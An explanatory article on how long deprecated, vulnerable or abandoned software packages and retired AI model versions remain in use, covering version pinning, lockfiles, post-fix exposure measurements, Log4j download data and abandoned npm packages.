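# How long unsafe AI components and model versions stay in use after they are deprecated

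## What it means for an unsafe component to stay in use

Most of the code and data in an AI application comes from people who have never seen it. A component is a model, library, agent template or tool server that an application uses but its developers did not create. Developers usually get components from a registry, a public service for publishing and downloading them. npm is the registry for JavaScript packages, PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust, and Hugging Face is the best-known registry for AI models. A package or application that uses a component is called its dependent.

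Developers sometimes find that a version they have published is unsafe. They can warn people, publish a fixed version or take the old one down, and a few can switch it off. The unsafe version usually stays in use even then, because most of the people and projects that depend on it have their own copy, which somebody has to replace. Researchers have measured how long this takes for software packages for years, but the data on AI components are newer and more limited.

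### The components of one small application

Suppose a bicycle shop uses a large language model to draft replies to customers' e-mails. The model runs on the computers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the shop's program sends it each request over the internet. Only a company that serves the model can withdraw it, and the shop has no copy to use instead. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says, "Requests to retired models fail." *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) contrasts this with a software library, which a developer can keep at an old version indefinitely.

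Even a shutdown may not end all use of a model. Some cloud companies set their own shutdown dates for other firms' models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, but Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave its shutdown date as August 23, four months later. Providers also sometimes reverse a withdrawal. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it after some paying users objected, and then set February 13, 2026 as the date for removing it from ChatGPT, while software developers kept their access (OpenAI, 2026).

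A second, smaller model separates orders from complaints. It is an open-weight model, which means its maker published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The shop downloaded them from Hugging Face to its own server. The maker or Hugging Face can delete the files from the site, but the shop's copy will still work.

A Python library sends requests to both models. Its maintainers can stop new installations of a release by withdrawing it from PyPI, but here too, copies already installed keep running.

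The assistant's instructions, list of tools and some of its code came from an agent template, a ready-made agent that users copy and adapt. (A skill is a smaller package of the same kind.) The template's author can correct or delete the original, but that doesn't change the shop's copy, which is now a few of the shop's own files, probably edited, that no installer compares with the source.

To look up an order, the model calls a tool server, a program that offers tools or data to an AI model, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the shop downloaded the server and runs it itself, the old version keeps working, as with the library. If the maker runs it, the maker can change it or turn it off for everyone at once.

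So the shop's owner could leave the application unchanged for two years, lose the hosted model on a date the provider chose, and still be running every other unsafe version the application started with.

### How an installer picks a version

Many packages number their releases by the rules in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*. Each version has a major, a minor and a patch number, in that order. A change that may break dependent software raises the major number, a new function that breaks nothing raises the minor number, and a bug fix that breaks nothing raises the patch number. The rules also forbid changing a release after publication, so a fix always has to be a new version, and the old version keeps its flaw.

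The developers of a dependent specify which versions of a component they accept. They can pin it, which means requiring one exact version, or let it float, which means accepting any version in a range so that new releases arrive automatically. The installer, the program that fetches packages, normally takes the highest version available in the range; Cargo's *Dependency Resolution* sets out this rule for Rust.

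In *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025) illustrate these choices with a real pair of npm packages. Hexo, a program for building blogs, uses Moment, a library for handling dates.

- In April 2015 Hexo 3.0.1 pinned Moment 2.9.0. It stayed there while Moment published 2.10.2 and 2.10.3.
- On May 20 Hexo 3.1.0 switched to the range ~2.10.3, which covers everything from 2.10.3 up to, but not including, 2.11.0. By late July installers were choosing Moment 2.10.6, with no edit to the range.
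- In January 2016 Moment published 2.11.0, just outside the range. On February 3 came 2.11.2, which fixed a security flaw. People who installed Hexo still got 2.10.6.
- On February 28 Hexo 3.2.0 moved the range to ~2.11.2.

Those last 25 days are Hexo's post-fix exposure time, the time a package keeps using a vulnerable version of a dependency after a fixed version exists. Hexo's version constraint was floating throughout, but the range it allowed did not include the fixed version.

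For a blogger who installs Hexo, Hexo is a direct dependency and Moment is an indirect one. The blogger didn't choose Moment and may not know it is there. In February 2016 the usual remedy was to wait for Hexo's maintainers. If Hexo had been abandoned, meaning that its maintainers had stopped working on it, whether or not they had said so, the wait would never have ended. When two packages require incompatible versions of the same library, Cargo builds both, so one application can contain both the fixed version and the vulnerable one.

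A lockfile records the exact versions used in a build so that later builds use the same ones. Cargo writes one at the first build and follows it until somebody runs the update command, so between updates a floating requirement has the same effect as a pin. Updating only a direct dependency may not replace an unsafe indirect one, because Cargo keeps the locked version of the indirect dependency unless the new release of the direct one requires a higher version. Lockfiles are still spreading in Python, where tools long used their own formats. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a common format, and the Python community accepted it on March 31, 2025.

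Developers have good reasons for this caution. A floating range accepts new releases automatically, and a new release may break the build or come from an attacker who has taken over the package. Rahman and colleagues note that security practitioners recommend pinning to keep out such malicious releases. However, pinning also keeps out security fixes.

Users of hosted models have a weaker version of the same choice. OpenAI lists both "gpt-5" and "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The dated name is pinned to one snapshot, while OpenAI can point the undated name at a newer one. Both names have the same shutdown date, December 11, 2026, so pinning keeps the model's behaviour stable only until then.

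### The states of a version

| State | What has happened | Can a new project get it? | Does an existing copy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded | The owner has published a newer version | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerable, with a fix | Someone has reported a flaw, and another version removes it | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerable, without a fix | Someone has reported a flaw, and no version removes it | Yes | Yes |
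| Deprecated | The owner has announced that people should no longer use it | Usually | Yes |
| Yanked | The owner has marked the release so that installers pass over it for new projects | Only in special cases | Yes |
| Deleted | The owner or the registry has removed the files | Not from that registry | Yes |
| Retired | The provider has stopped serving a hosted model | No | No copy exists, and requests fail |

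A version can become superseded or vulnerable without anyone deciding that it should, but an owner, registry or provider has to decide to deprecate, yank, delete or retire it. A version can be in several of these states at once. In February 2016, for example, Moment 2.10.6 was both superseded and vulnerable, and installers kept selecting it for Hexo. Yanking it might have interrupted that, since installers skip yanked releases, though PyPI's *Yanking* makes an exception for anyone who has pinned that exact version. Much of the research covers only flaws that have a fix. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, call a dependency vulnerable only once a fixed version exists, because until then its dependents have no easy remedy.

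"Deprecated" is the word most likely to cause confusion, because npm and model providers use it differently. On npm, it is a warning. The package's owner attaches a message that the installer prints when someone installs the package, as npm's *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions* explains. The package continues to work indefinitely, and removing it from npm is a separate step called unpublishing. Model providers use "deprecated" for a limited period before shutdown. When OpenAI deprecates a model, it announces the model's retirement, and customers can use the model until the shutdown date. Google's *Gemini deprecations* likewise uses "deprecation" for the announcement and "shutdown" for the point when the model is turned off.

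Providers do not always follow these definitions strictly. Anthropic deprecated one model on June 9, 2026 and listed its retirement date as to be announced. According to Google's notes of December 1, 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, some deprecated Gemini models get automatic routing, so existing applications may continue to work after the change. Their developers may then never see the failed requests that would otherwise force them to act.

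Deprecation is also a poor indicator that a component is unsafe. *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems* (2021) found, in a sample of npm deprecation messages, that the most common reason for deprecating a whole package, at 49%, was that its development had ended. Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. A count of deprecated components still in use therefore includes some that are unsafe and others that are only old.

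### Two meanings of "unsafe"

A security flaw is a defect in a component's code that lets an attacker read data or run programs without the owner's permission. A patch removes the defect and is meant to change nothing else. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 28 such flaws in AI products among those that attackers were first found to be exploiting in the first half of the year. Intruders who got in through Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines.

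A model can also be unsafe even if all the code around it is correct. It may give dangerous instructions, invent medical facts, or obey a command hidden in an e-mail it was supposed to summarize. Such behaviour comes from the model's weights, so engineers can't fix it by correcting a line of code. Developers can add filters that catch some of the bad output, but these leave the model unchanged. To fix the behaviour itself, the maker has to train the model further and publish the result, which is a different model and will also answer differently in places unrelated to the fault.

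Switching models takes more work than applying a patch. Kim found that some replacements rejected settings the old model had accepted, so changing the model's name in the code did not restore service. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers before they switch. If the shop had paid for a fine-tuned model, meaning one with extra training on the shop's own e-mails, it would become unavailable on the same day as its base model.

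Time in use is also easier to measure for security flaws, which usually have a disclosure date and a first fixed version to count from, than for bad behaviour, which often has neither. A provider that judges a hosted model dangerous can withdraw it quickly. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to shorten its usual notice period for safety or compliance reasons. Providers cannot withdraw weights that users have already downloaded.

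### Why the tail matters

The tail is the continued use of a version long after its owner withdrew it. For security flaws, the danger begins early. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that the average gap between disclosure and exploitation was three days. By that measure, Hexo's 25 days would have been far too long if anyone had wanted to attack.

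Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are published. The flaws that Garrity newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026 equalled only 1.4% of the number published in the same months. For 23.43% of the exploited flaws, evidence of attacks dated from the day of publication or earlier, so even a prompt update may have come too late. But the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, much longer than Rapid7's three days, probably because Garrity's 495 flaws include many that had been public for months or years, whereas Rapid7 counted a small set of severe ones. The longer figure is more relevant to versions that stay in use for a long time. Half of Garrity's flaws had no known attack until at least 80 days after publication, and anyone still on the old version by then was exposed when the attacks began.

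A fix can increase the risk to people who do not install it, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google found an AI tool built to turn security patches into working attacks. Such tools still account for a minority of attacks at most, since AI played an operational role in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked. Attackers hardly need them to exploit old flaws, as shown by the long persistence of a severe flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, after it became public in 2021. Unsafe model behaviour may involve no attacker at all, and the harm then depends on how many people keep asking the old model questions.

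### Half-life and censoring

The half-life of a withdrawn version is the time in which half of those using it stop using it. If users left at a constant rate, with a half-life of h months, the share remaining after t months would be

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With h at three months, a quarter of the users would remain after six months and about 6% after a year.

Real users do not leave at a constant rate. Some belong to a group that will never leave, such as dormant dependents, which publish no further releases and so will never drop a withdrawn component. If d is the share of such users, the formula becomes

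$$S(t) = d + (1-d) \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

If d is 20% and h stays at three months for everyone else (both numbers are invented), half of all users have moved after a little over four months. The share remaining falls to 25% after a year but never reaches 12.5%, because 20% of users never move. A half-life alone can therefore describe the users who were going to move anyway and leave out those who never will.

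Studies can also end before some users have moved, a problem called censoring. If the data on Hexo had stopped on February 20, 2016, they would have shown 17 days of exposure and no end, and the right entry would have been "at least 17 days". Counting such a case as finished, or dropping it, makes use look shorter than it is, because the longest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Rahman and colleagues use survival analysis, a statistical method that can include such cases as minimum durations. Kim uses a simpler method in part of the analysis of retired models, leaving out any model that had been off for less than 28 days when data collection ended.

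## How long packages keep using vulnerable versions after a fix

A vulnerable version can stay in use because the component's maintainers are slow to publish a fix, or because the people who depend on the component are slow to adopt the fix. Hexo was exposed for 25 days because of a delay in adoption. Most of the evidence from package registries also shows delays in adoption. Maintainers often publish a fix within days, but many dependents then take more than a year to adopt it.

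### How quickly maintainers publish a fix

*Post-Advisory Exposure*, by Wetter and Ringland, uses deps.dev, Google's public database of packages and their dependencies, to measure the time from a security advisory, the public notice of a flaw, to the first release that removed the flaw. In npm and PyPI, maintainers had fixed almost 60% of the flaws before the advisory appeared. This happens when whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and waits for a fix before making it public. On July 26, for example, the security company Socket reported a critical flaw in next-auth, an npm package that websites use to log people in. The maintainers released fixed versions on August 1, two days before the advisory.

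For Rust packages the figure was only about 16%, partly because many Rust maintainers publish the fix on the same day as the advisory, which counts as a very short delay instead of none. Of the Rust flaws fixed after the advisory, 70% were fixed within 30 days. Many of the late fixes in npm and PyPI also came within 30 days. In all three registries some fixes took much longer, and an unmaintained package may never get one.

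These figures somewhat overstate how quickly maintainers fix flaws. Advisory databases rarely record when a maintainer first heard of a flaw, so Wetter and Ringland had to measure from the advisory, which means the six days that next-auth's maintainers needed count as zero. Wetter and Ringland also treated a package as fixed once its newest major version was safe, so users who can't leave an older major version may still lack a fix.

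Sonatype's *State of the Software Supply Chain* (2024) reports that 95% of the vulnerable releases people downloaded already had a fix, so missing fixes explain little of the vulnerable code that people install. Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, and also sells tools that find and block vulnerable components.

### Post-fix exposure time

Rahman, Zahan and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages*, measured the delay on the users' side. (The same lead author wrote the later study with the Hexo example.)

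Floating requirements make this delay hard to measure, because the version they lead to depends on the day of installation. In July 2011 a release of the web framework Express accepted any version of a library called qs from 0.0.6 upwards. Someone who installed that release in mid-2024 would have got qs 6.12.0, which had come out that May. Subtracting one release date from the other gives an update delay of minus 4,680 days. To avoid such results, the authors reconstruct what an installer would have picked at each point in the past:

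1. They take a package together with one of its direct dependencies and cut the pair's history into intervals at every date on which either had a new release. Within an interval neither changes, so an installer would pick the same version throughout.
2. For each interval, they work out which version of the dependency the installer would have picked from the releases available then.
3. They mark the interval as exposed if that version has a known flaw and a fixed version is already out.
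4. They add up the exposed days over all the package's dependencies and divide by the number of dependencies.

If package *i* has *n* dependencies, and *e* is the number of exposed days for each dependency *j*, then

$$\text{PFET}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} e_{ij}$$

Here is an example with made-up dates. The package always pins its dependency, and every version of the dependency before 2.0.1 has the same flaw.

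| Interval | What happens at the start | Version in use | Newest version | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 to March 1 | The package adopts 1.0.7 | 1.0.7 | 1.0.7 | No, there is no fix |
| March 1 to April 1 | Version 2.0.0 comes out | 1.0.7 | 2.0.0 | No, 2.0.0 has the flaw too |
| April 1 to May 1 | The package moves to 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 | No, there is no fix |
| May 1 to June 1 | Version 2.0.1 comes out with the fix | 2.0.0 | 2.0.1 | Yes, 31 days |
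| June 1 to July 1 | The package has a new release but keeps 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 | 2.0.1 | Yes, 30 days |
| From July 1 | The package moves to 2.0.1 | 2.0.1 | 2.0.1 | No |

The package took 61 days after the fix to drop the vulnerable version. If it has three other dependencies that never had a flaw, its post-fix exposure time is only 61 divided by 4, or about 15 days.

The algorithm printed in the paper is looser than this definition. It marks an interval as exposed when the version in use is vulnerable and out of date, without checking whether any newer version contains the fix. In the example, it would also count March, for a total of 92 days. If the program used for the paper works the same way, the paper's figures are somewhat too high.

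Rahman and colleagues applied the method to 2.9 million packages from npm, PyPI and Cargo (crates.io). The data set covers releases from 2004 to 2023 and includes 26,618 known vulnerabilities. They excluded packages with fewer than five versions, or less than 30 days between first and last release, as probable toy projects. The shares in the third column are calculated from their package counts.

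| Registry | Packages ever exposed | Share of packages measured | Mean exposure | Standard deviation | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 219,310 | 16% | 962 days | 684 days | 4,295 days |
| PyPI | 4,930 | 4% | 436 days | 425 days | 3,301 days |
| Cargo | 313 | 3% | 366 days | 422 days | 2,545 days |

The fourth column adds up a package's exposure over its whole life and divides it by the number of dependencies, so npm's mean of 962 days is not the time npm packages take to patch. A package can reach that figure through one long delay or through several shorter ones with different flaws, and dividing by the number of dependencies lowers the figure. The means also cover only packages that were exposed at some point. Counting all the others as zero reduces the mean to about 154 days for npm, 17 for PyPI and 12 for Cargo. For packages still exposed when the data ended in 2023, the figure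 is too low because it leaves out any later exposure.

The npm mean is surprisingly high for an average over all dependencies. The npm packages in the data have about 14 dependencies each, and fewer than 1% of npm packages had a recorded vulnerability. Popular packages are more likely to have one, but the authors may still have averaged only over the affected dependencies, even though their formula includes all of them.

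The paper also measures time out of date, the number of days on which a package did not use the newest version of a dependency, vulnerable or not. The mean is 582 days in npm, 166 in Cargo and 109 in PyPI. (The text also calls 582 days the npm median, but the table lists it as the mean.) Mean exposure is higher than mean time out of date in every registry because the time-out-of-date averages include packages that never had a vulnerable dependency. For any single package, exposure can't be longer than time out of date.

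The authors suggest using time out of date as a stand-in for exposure where data on vulnerabilities are scarce. That would be useful for AI components, but the evidence is moderate. The three correlation coefficients between the measures are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, and the two distributions match only up to about 900 days. The authors also ran five statistical tests for a difference between the distributions. None found a difference in samples of 10, which are too small to show much, but in the full data all five did once the samples reached 200.

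Cargo's first-place ranking among the three registries is based on 313 packages. Cargo is also the newest of the three, so its packages have had less time to accumulate exposure.

### How long until half of the dependents have moved

In a 2018 study of npm, Decan and colleagues found that half of the packages depending on a vulnerable one needed nearly 14 months to deal with it, as Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues report in *Securing Dependencies*. If packages dealt with vulnerabilities at a constant rate, a half-life of 14 months would imply a mean of 14 / ln 2, or about 20 months (roughly 615 days). The npm mean of 962 days is more than 50% longer. The gap probably comes partly from adding several flaws together and partly from packages that stopped publishing releases years ago.

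Decan and colleagues also found that the dependents took significantly longer to fix vulnerabilities than the maintainers of the vulnerable packages did. Prana and colleagues (2021), whose work Mohayeji and colleagues also summarize, similarly concluded that vulnerable dependencies persisted mainly because applications updated late, and less because the flaw survived from one release of the library to the next. Many developers don't know that their dependencies are vulnerable. When Kula and colleagues asked developers of affected projects in 2018, 69% had been unaware.

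### Why fixes do not reach Java projects by themselves

A Java project normally names a single version of each library it uses. Ringland and Wetter's *After the Advisory* found that more than 99% of the dependency requirements on Maven Central take this form. These requirements are "soft", meaning that the build tool Maven may choose another version in rare cases, for instance when a different one is already in the dependency graph. Otherwise, Maven keeps installing the named version, however old, until somebody edits the requirement.

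When the Log4j flaw became public in December 2021, more than 17,000 packages on Maven Central used a vulnerable version, but only about 4,000 of them depended on Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through other packages. Suppose an application uses library A, which uses library B, which uses Log4j. B's maintainers have to publish a release that names the fixed Log4j, then A's maintainers have to publish one that names the new B, and only then can the application's owner get the fix by updating A. The owner can instead set a minimum version of Log4j for the whole dependency graph, provided that B works with that version, but many people rely on their tools' default behaviour and never do this.

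Just under a week after the disclosure, around 13% of the affected packages had a release that fixed the flaw, and after ten days 25% did. More than six months after the disclosure, the share was only about 40%, which Ringland and Wetter called "amazing progress" given how tangled the dependencies were. More than half of the packages fixed by then had been fixed in the first ten days. The half-life was therefore longer than six months, even though the flaw had been in the news all over the world.

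In npm, about three quarters of requirements float, so many projects would have received a fix like this at the next installation. Fixes can spread this way within days. In January 2022, the developer of colors, an npm package on which more than 100,000 others depended, deliberately published broken versions, and around half of the dependents picked them up automatically. In less than 72 hours, 43% of the affected packages were safe again. Only a little over 1% had published a release of their own, and the rest received those repairs automatically.

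This is consistent with npm having the worst exposure figures, because those figures leave out packages whose version range includes the fix, which get it straight away. The 962 days describe only packages whose requirements kept the fix out, so they are a poor measure of how fast an ordinary fix spreads through npm.

### Log4j, four years after the fix

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, let attackers run code on other people's servers. The first fixed version, 2.15.0, reached Maven Central at 00:26 UTC on December 10, 2021, according to Sonatype's *Log4Shell by the Numbers*. Further problems came to light, and Sonatype's *Log4Shell Help for Central Publishers* (2021) records that by December 28 the Log4j team recommended 2.17.1. By January 3 the team had also published fixed versions for older versions of Java. Anyone who wanted to stay fully up to date had to update more than once in the three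 weeks after the first fix.

Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it can see what share of Log4j downloads are of vulnerable versions. Its press release *Critical Log4j Vulnerability Still Being Downloaded 40% of the Time* (2022) put that share at 40%. The release is dated December 2022, but its total of nearly five million downloads since the vulnerability was disclosed fits December 2021. Sonatype told IT Pro that the share was 43% in January 2022 (*Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, 2022). The often-repeated figure of 41% comes from a public dashboard that Sonatype set up after the disclosure, and covers downloads from February 4 to March 10, 2022. Dark Reading, a security news site, publicized that figure in an article that SoS-VO's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* summarizes.

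Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025, about 13% of which were vulnerable versions. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) gives a full-year count of more than 42 million vulnerable downloads, also 13% of the total.

| Period | Vulnerable share of Log4j downloads |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | 40% |
| January 2022 | 43% |
| February 4 to March 10, 2022 | 41% |
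| 2023 | 30–35% |
| 2024 | 13% |
| 2025 | 13% |

From late February 2022 to the middle of 2025 is about 3.3 years. If the share fell at a constant rate over that time, its half-life was

$$h = \frac{3.3}{\log_2(41/13)} \approx \frac{3.3}{1.66} \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

The vulnerable share of downloads did not fall at a constant rate, though. Most downloads had moved to a fixed version within two weeks of the disclosure, and then the share hardly changed for three months. Between early 2022 and Sonatype's 2023 report, it fell at a rate that would have taken nearly five years to halve it. It dropped by more than half over the following year and has not fallen since. A halving time of two years is a fair summary of the whole period but a poor forecast, because the share appears to have levelled off in the last two figures.

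The number of vulnerable downloads has fallen far less than their share of all downloads. The dashboard showed 31.4 million downloads of Log4j in the three months after the disclosure, or about 10.5 million a month. At a vulnerable share of 41%, that is roughly 4.3 million vulnerable downloads a month. In 2025 there were still about 3.5 million a month, while safe downloads had grown nearly fourfold. If both counts cover the same files, vulnerable downloads would take more than ten years to halve at this pace.

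Among the ten countries with the most developers, the vulnerable share in 2025 ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. It was 9% in the United States and 28% in China.

Log4j is also close to a best case, because the flaw was severe and famous, and users can switch to later versions without changing their code. In the same month, December 2021, JDOM 2, a Java library for handling XML files, got a fix for a flaw that lets attackers crash a program. The update was small, from 2.0.6 to 2.0.6.1, but hardly anyone outside the field heard of it, and the vulnerable version still made up 58% of downloads in 2025. Even if all downloads were vulnerable at the start, that corresponds to a half-life of more than four years.

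Fixes are adopted more slowly when updating is harder. Commons Lang 2.6, a collection of helper functions for Java, has a flaw that is fixed only in the 3.x series, and moving to 3.x means rewriting code. In the months after the fix came out in July 2025, 99.88% of the downloads Sonatype counted were of the vulnerable version.

Sonatype attributes most of this to neglect. Developers pin a version once, copy the build file from one project to the next and don't look at it again. In other cases, the library is a dependency of another library, and no team feels responsible for it. A few downloads are deliberate. Researchers and attackers fetch vulnerable versions to test them, and Ilkka Turunen of Sonatype told IT Pro that some organisations are legally required to be able to rebuild old software.

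### Why downloads are not users

These percentages are shares of downloads, not of users. Sonatype says in its description of method that downloads are "events, not installs or unique apps", and it repeats the point in its *Methodology* for the 2026 report. Many companies automatically rebuild and test their programs after every change, often on a fresh machine that has no saved copies of the libraries and must download the same files again.

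The share of Log4j downloads that are vulnerable can differ widely from the share of teams using a vulnerable version. Suppose one team in ten uses a vulnerable version and downloads it 30 times a month because it runs each build on a fresh machine, while the other nine keep saved copies and each download the library once a month. Then 30 of the 39 monthly downloads, or 77%, are vulnerable. If the habits were reversed, only one download in 271, or 0.4%, would be vulnerable, though one team in ten would still be at risk.

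Download habits differ enough that a few large companies could change the Log4j share by fixing or breaking their build settings, without anyone changing a version. In figures Sonatype published in 2026, computers at the three largest cloud providers made 86% of all downloads from Maven Central. Projects that use the build tool Gradle repeated downloads about four times as often as those that use Maven. Of the 200 organisations that repeated the most downloads, 17% did so more than 1,000 times in one week.

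Download counts can also miss users. A program built in 2020 and still running adds no new downloads, even if it is vulnerable. A company may also keep its own copy of a library on an internal server for hundreds of projects, which then appear on Maven Central as a single download.

Counting applications directly gives a rough check on the download share. Veracode, a company that scans software for flaws, did this in late 2023 and found that 2.8% of applications ran a version with Log4Shell, according to TechRadar's *Log4j could still be a major security worry for businesses everywhere* (2023). Vulnerable versions made up 30–35% of downloads that year, more than ten times as high a share. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Veracode's customers pay to have their software checked and are probably more careful than most. Still, the size of the gap suggests that repeated downloads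 by a minority of projects inflate the download share considerably.

The same scan found that about 32% of applications ran Log4j 1.2, a problem the Log4Shell figures leave out. This older series has had no support since August 2015 and has three critical flaws of its own. For Log4Shell alone, the 2.8% is probably closer than the download figure to the share of applications at risk at the time.

The press often confuses downloads with installations. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* (2024) reported Sonatype's figure of 13% of downloads as 13% of "active Log4j installations", which nobody had measured.

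Sonatype sells products that block vulnerable downloads, so it has a commercial interest in these numbers looking alarming, and outsiders can't check its counts against the registry's logs. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. The 2026 report counts more than 619 million downloads in 2025 of Log4j files that are both affected by Log4Shell and out of support. That is about twice the total the same report implies for all Log4j downloads, so the two counts must cover different sets of files.

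Download data are more reliable for following a change over time. In a talk on IT Revolution's site, a Sonatype speaker compared using them to tracking COVID through wastewater. The data showed that some projects had moved to the fixed version of Log4j within one or two days, long before anyone could have surveyed them.

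## Abandoned packages that nobody will fix

Unlike Log4j, the tiny npm package parsejson has no fixed version for its users to move to. The package reads text in the JSON data format, and its last release, 0.0.3, came out in October 2016. GitLab's *GMS-2017-211* (2017) warned that every version had a flaw that lets an attacker stall a program by sending it specially written text. A second GitLab entry, *CVE-2017-16113* (2018), rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and lists no solution. There is still no fix, and the owner has archived the code. According to ecosyste.ms, a public index of open-source packages, parsejson nevertheless had 1.52 million downloads in one month in spring 2026, and 149,707 code repositories depended on it.

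GitLab advises using JSON.parse() instead, a function built into JavaScript that does the same job. This requires someone to edit the code. A floating version range doesn't help, because there is no new release for the installer to pick.

The measures of slow patching that Rahman and colleagues used do not capture this case. Post-fix exposure time and time out of date are both zero for anyone using version 0.0.3, because no fixed or newer version exists.

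*Weekend at Bernie's* (2026), a count of unmaintained packages, describes two ways that packages go unfixed. Sometimes nobody answers the security report, and the advisory eventually appears without a fixed version. In other cases somebody writes a fix, but the only account that can publish the package belongs to a person who has left. Linux distributions can work around this because their packagers patch the software they ship, but the registries for programming languages have nobody in that role.

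An abandoned package can also keep its users from getting fixes to the packages it depends on. This would have happened with Hexo and Moment if nobody had updated the range of Moment versions that Hexo accepts.

That leaves the user to replace the package, fork it (maintain their own copy of the source code or switch to somebody else's), or accept the risk. Companies can sometimes pay for a fork. Sonatype describes a growing market of vendors that write security patches for versions the original maintainers no longer support.

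### How researchers recognise an abandoned package

An explicit notice is the clearest sign that a package has been abandoned. The owner can archive the repository on GitHub, which makes it read-only and adds a banner, or write in the README file that maintenance has ended. But most maintainers who stop work on a package never announce it. HeroDevs, a company that sells support for end-of-life software, writes that maintainers usually "just stop responding". Notices can also be wrong, since some maintainers publish a small patch after announcing the end of maintenance.

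Researchers therefore also look for long gaps in activity, but a finished package can have a long gap without being abandoned. Coelho and Valente, in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017), asked 118 developers whose projects had gone a year without a commit (a recorded change to the code) whether they had stopped maintaining them. Of these, 101 said they had and 17 said they had not. Some of the 17 were working outside the main repository. Another considered the project finished: "this thing works great and needs no updates for any reason".

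*Weekend at Bernie's* tries to identify abandoned packages by checking whether anyone still responds to issues and proposed changes. It covers the 5,874 repositories behind the most heavily used packages in 16 package managers, as of May 2026. It counts a repository as dead if its owner has archived it, or if people filed issues or proposed changes in the past year and nobody with the power to act on them did anything.

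| State of the repository | Share |
|---|---|
| Regular development or a release in the past year | 48.8% |
| Little development, but someone still responds | 20.2% |
| Dead | 12.1% |
| Unknown, because nobody filed anything | 18.9% |

Between 12% and 31% of the packages are dead, depending on how many of the maintainers whose responsiveness is unknown would answer. Many of these maintainers' packages are tiny npm utilities that nobody has reason to complain about. Counting only archived repositories would have missed 391 of the 713 dead ones. Across the whole set, 110 published advisories had no fixed version.

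Version lag, the distance between the version in use and the newest one, is an even worse signal, because an abandoned package has no new releases to fall behind. *MALTA* (2026) tested this on 11,047 packages from the Linux distribution Debian. Of those that looked low-risk by version lag, 62.2% became high-risk once the study added signs of abandonment. The reclassified packages had gone an average of 2,019 days, about five and a half years, without a commit. Some of them are probably finished, so 62.2% is better read as the share that version lag can't show to be safe than as the share in danger.

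### Abandonment among widely used npm packages

The best data on what users do after a package is abandoned come from Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*. They started with the npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They then removed those that shared a repository or had never shown much activity, which left 28,100 packages.

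The researchers counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had explicitly announced it, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years with none. They made the second rule this strict because allowing even three commits a year included too many finished packages that somebody was still maintaining. As a result, they missed projects that fade out slowly. They could also apply the rule only to the middle two of the six years, since it needs two years of data on either side.

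Even so, they found 4,108 abandoned packages, or 15%. These had been about as popular as the others, so a developer could not have avoided them by picking packages with many downloads or stars.

To find out who was exposed, the team checked a random sample of 60,000 out of about two million GitHub projects that had at some point depended on one of these packages. From the sample, they estimated that 283,207 projects depended directly on a package when it was abandoned, and that only 78,023 of those had any commits afterwards. This averages 19 active projects per abandoned package, few enough for a departing maintainer to write to all of them if GitHub offered a reliable way to find them. The count excludes private code and projects that depended on a package only indirectly.

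Miller and colleagues then followed the active projects in the sample until September 2023, and did the same for projects facing an ordinary update or a security fix. The first two columns include only projects that had to respond manually.

| What happened to the dependency | Projects that responded | Average time for those that did | Handled automatically by a floating range |
|---|---|---|---|
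| Its maintainers abandoned it | 18% | 13.5 months | None |
| A new release came out | 17% | 10.5 months | 33% |
| A security fix came out | 44% | 8.5 months | 70% |

Developers manually drop abandoned packages about as often as they manually install ordinary updates, but the totals in the last column differ much more. If 70% of the affected projects get a security fix automatically and 44% of the rest install it themselves, about 83% end up with it, while the total for abandonment stays at 18%.

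The 13.5 months is an average over only the 419 projects that removed the package, not a half-life for all 2,288 projects, because it leaves out the 1,869 that kept it. Some of those 1,869 stopped development during the study and had less time to act, so a project that stays active for many years has a more than 18% chance of removing the package. But the 18% excludes every project that had no commits after the abandonment. With those included, only about 5% of the exposed projects in the sample (419 of 8,305) removed the package. Many of the rest are old hobby projects that perhaps nobody runs any more, but the figure gives an idea of how large the dormant share can be.

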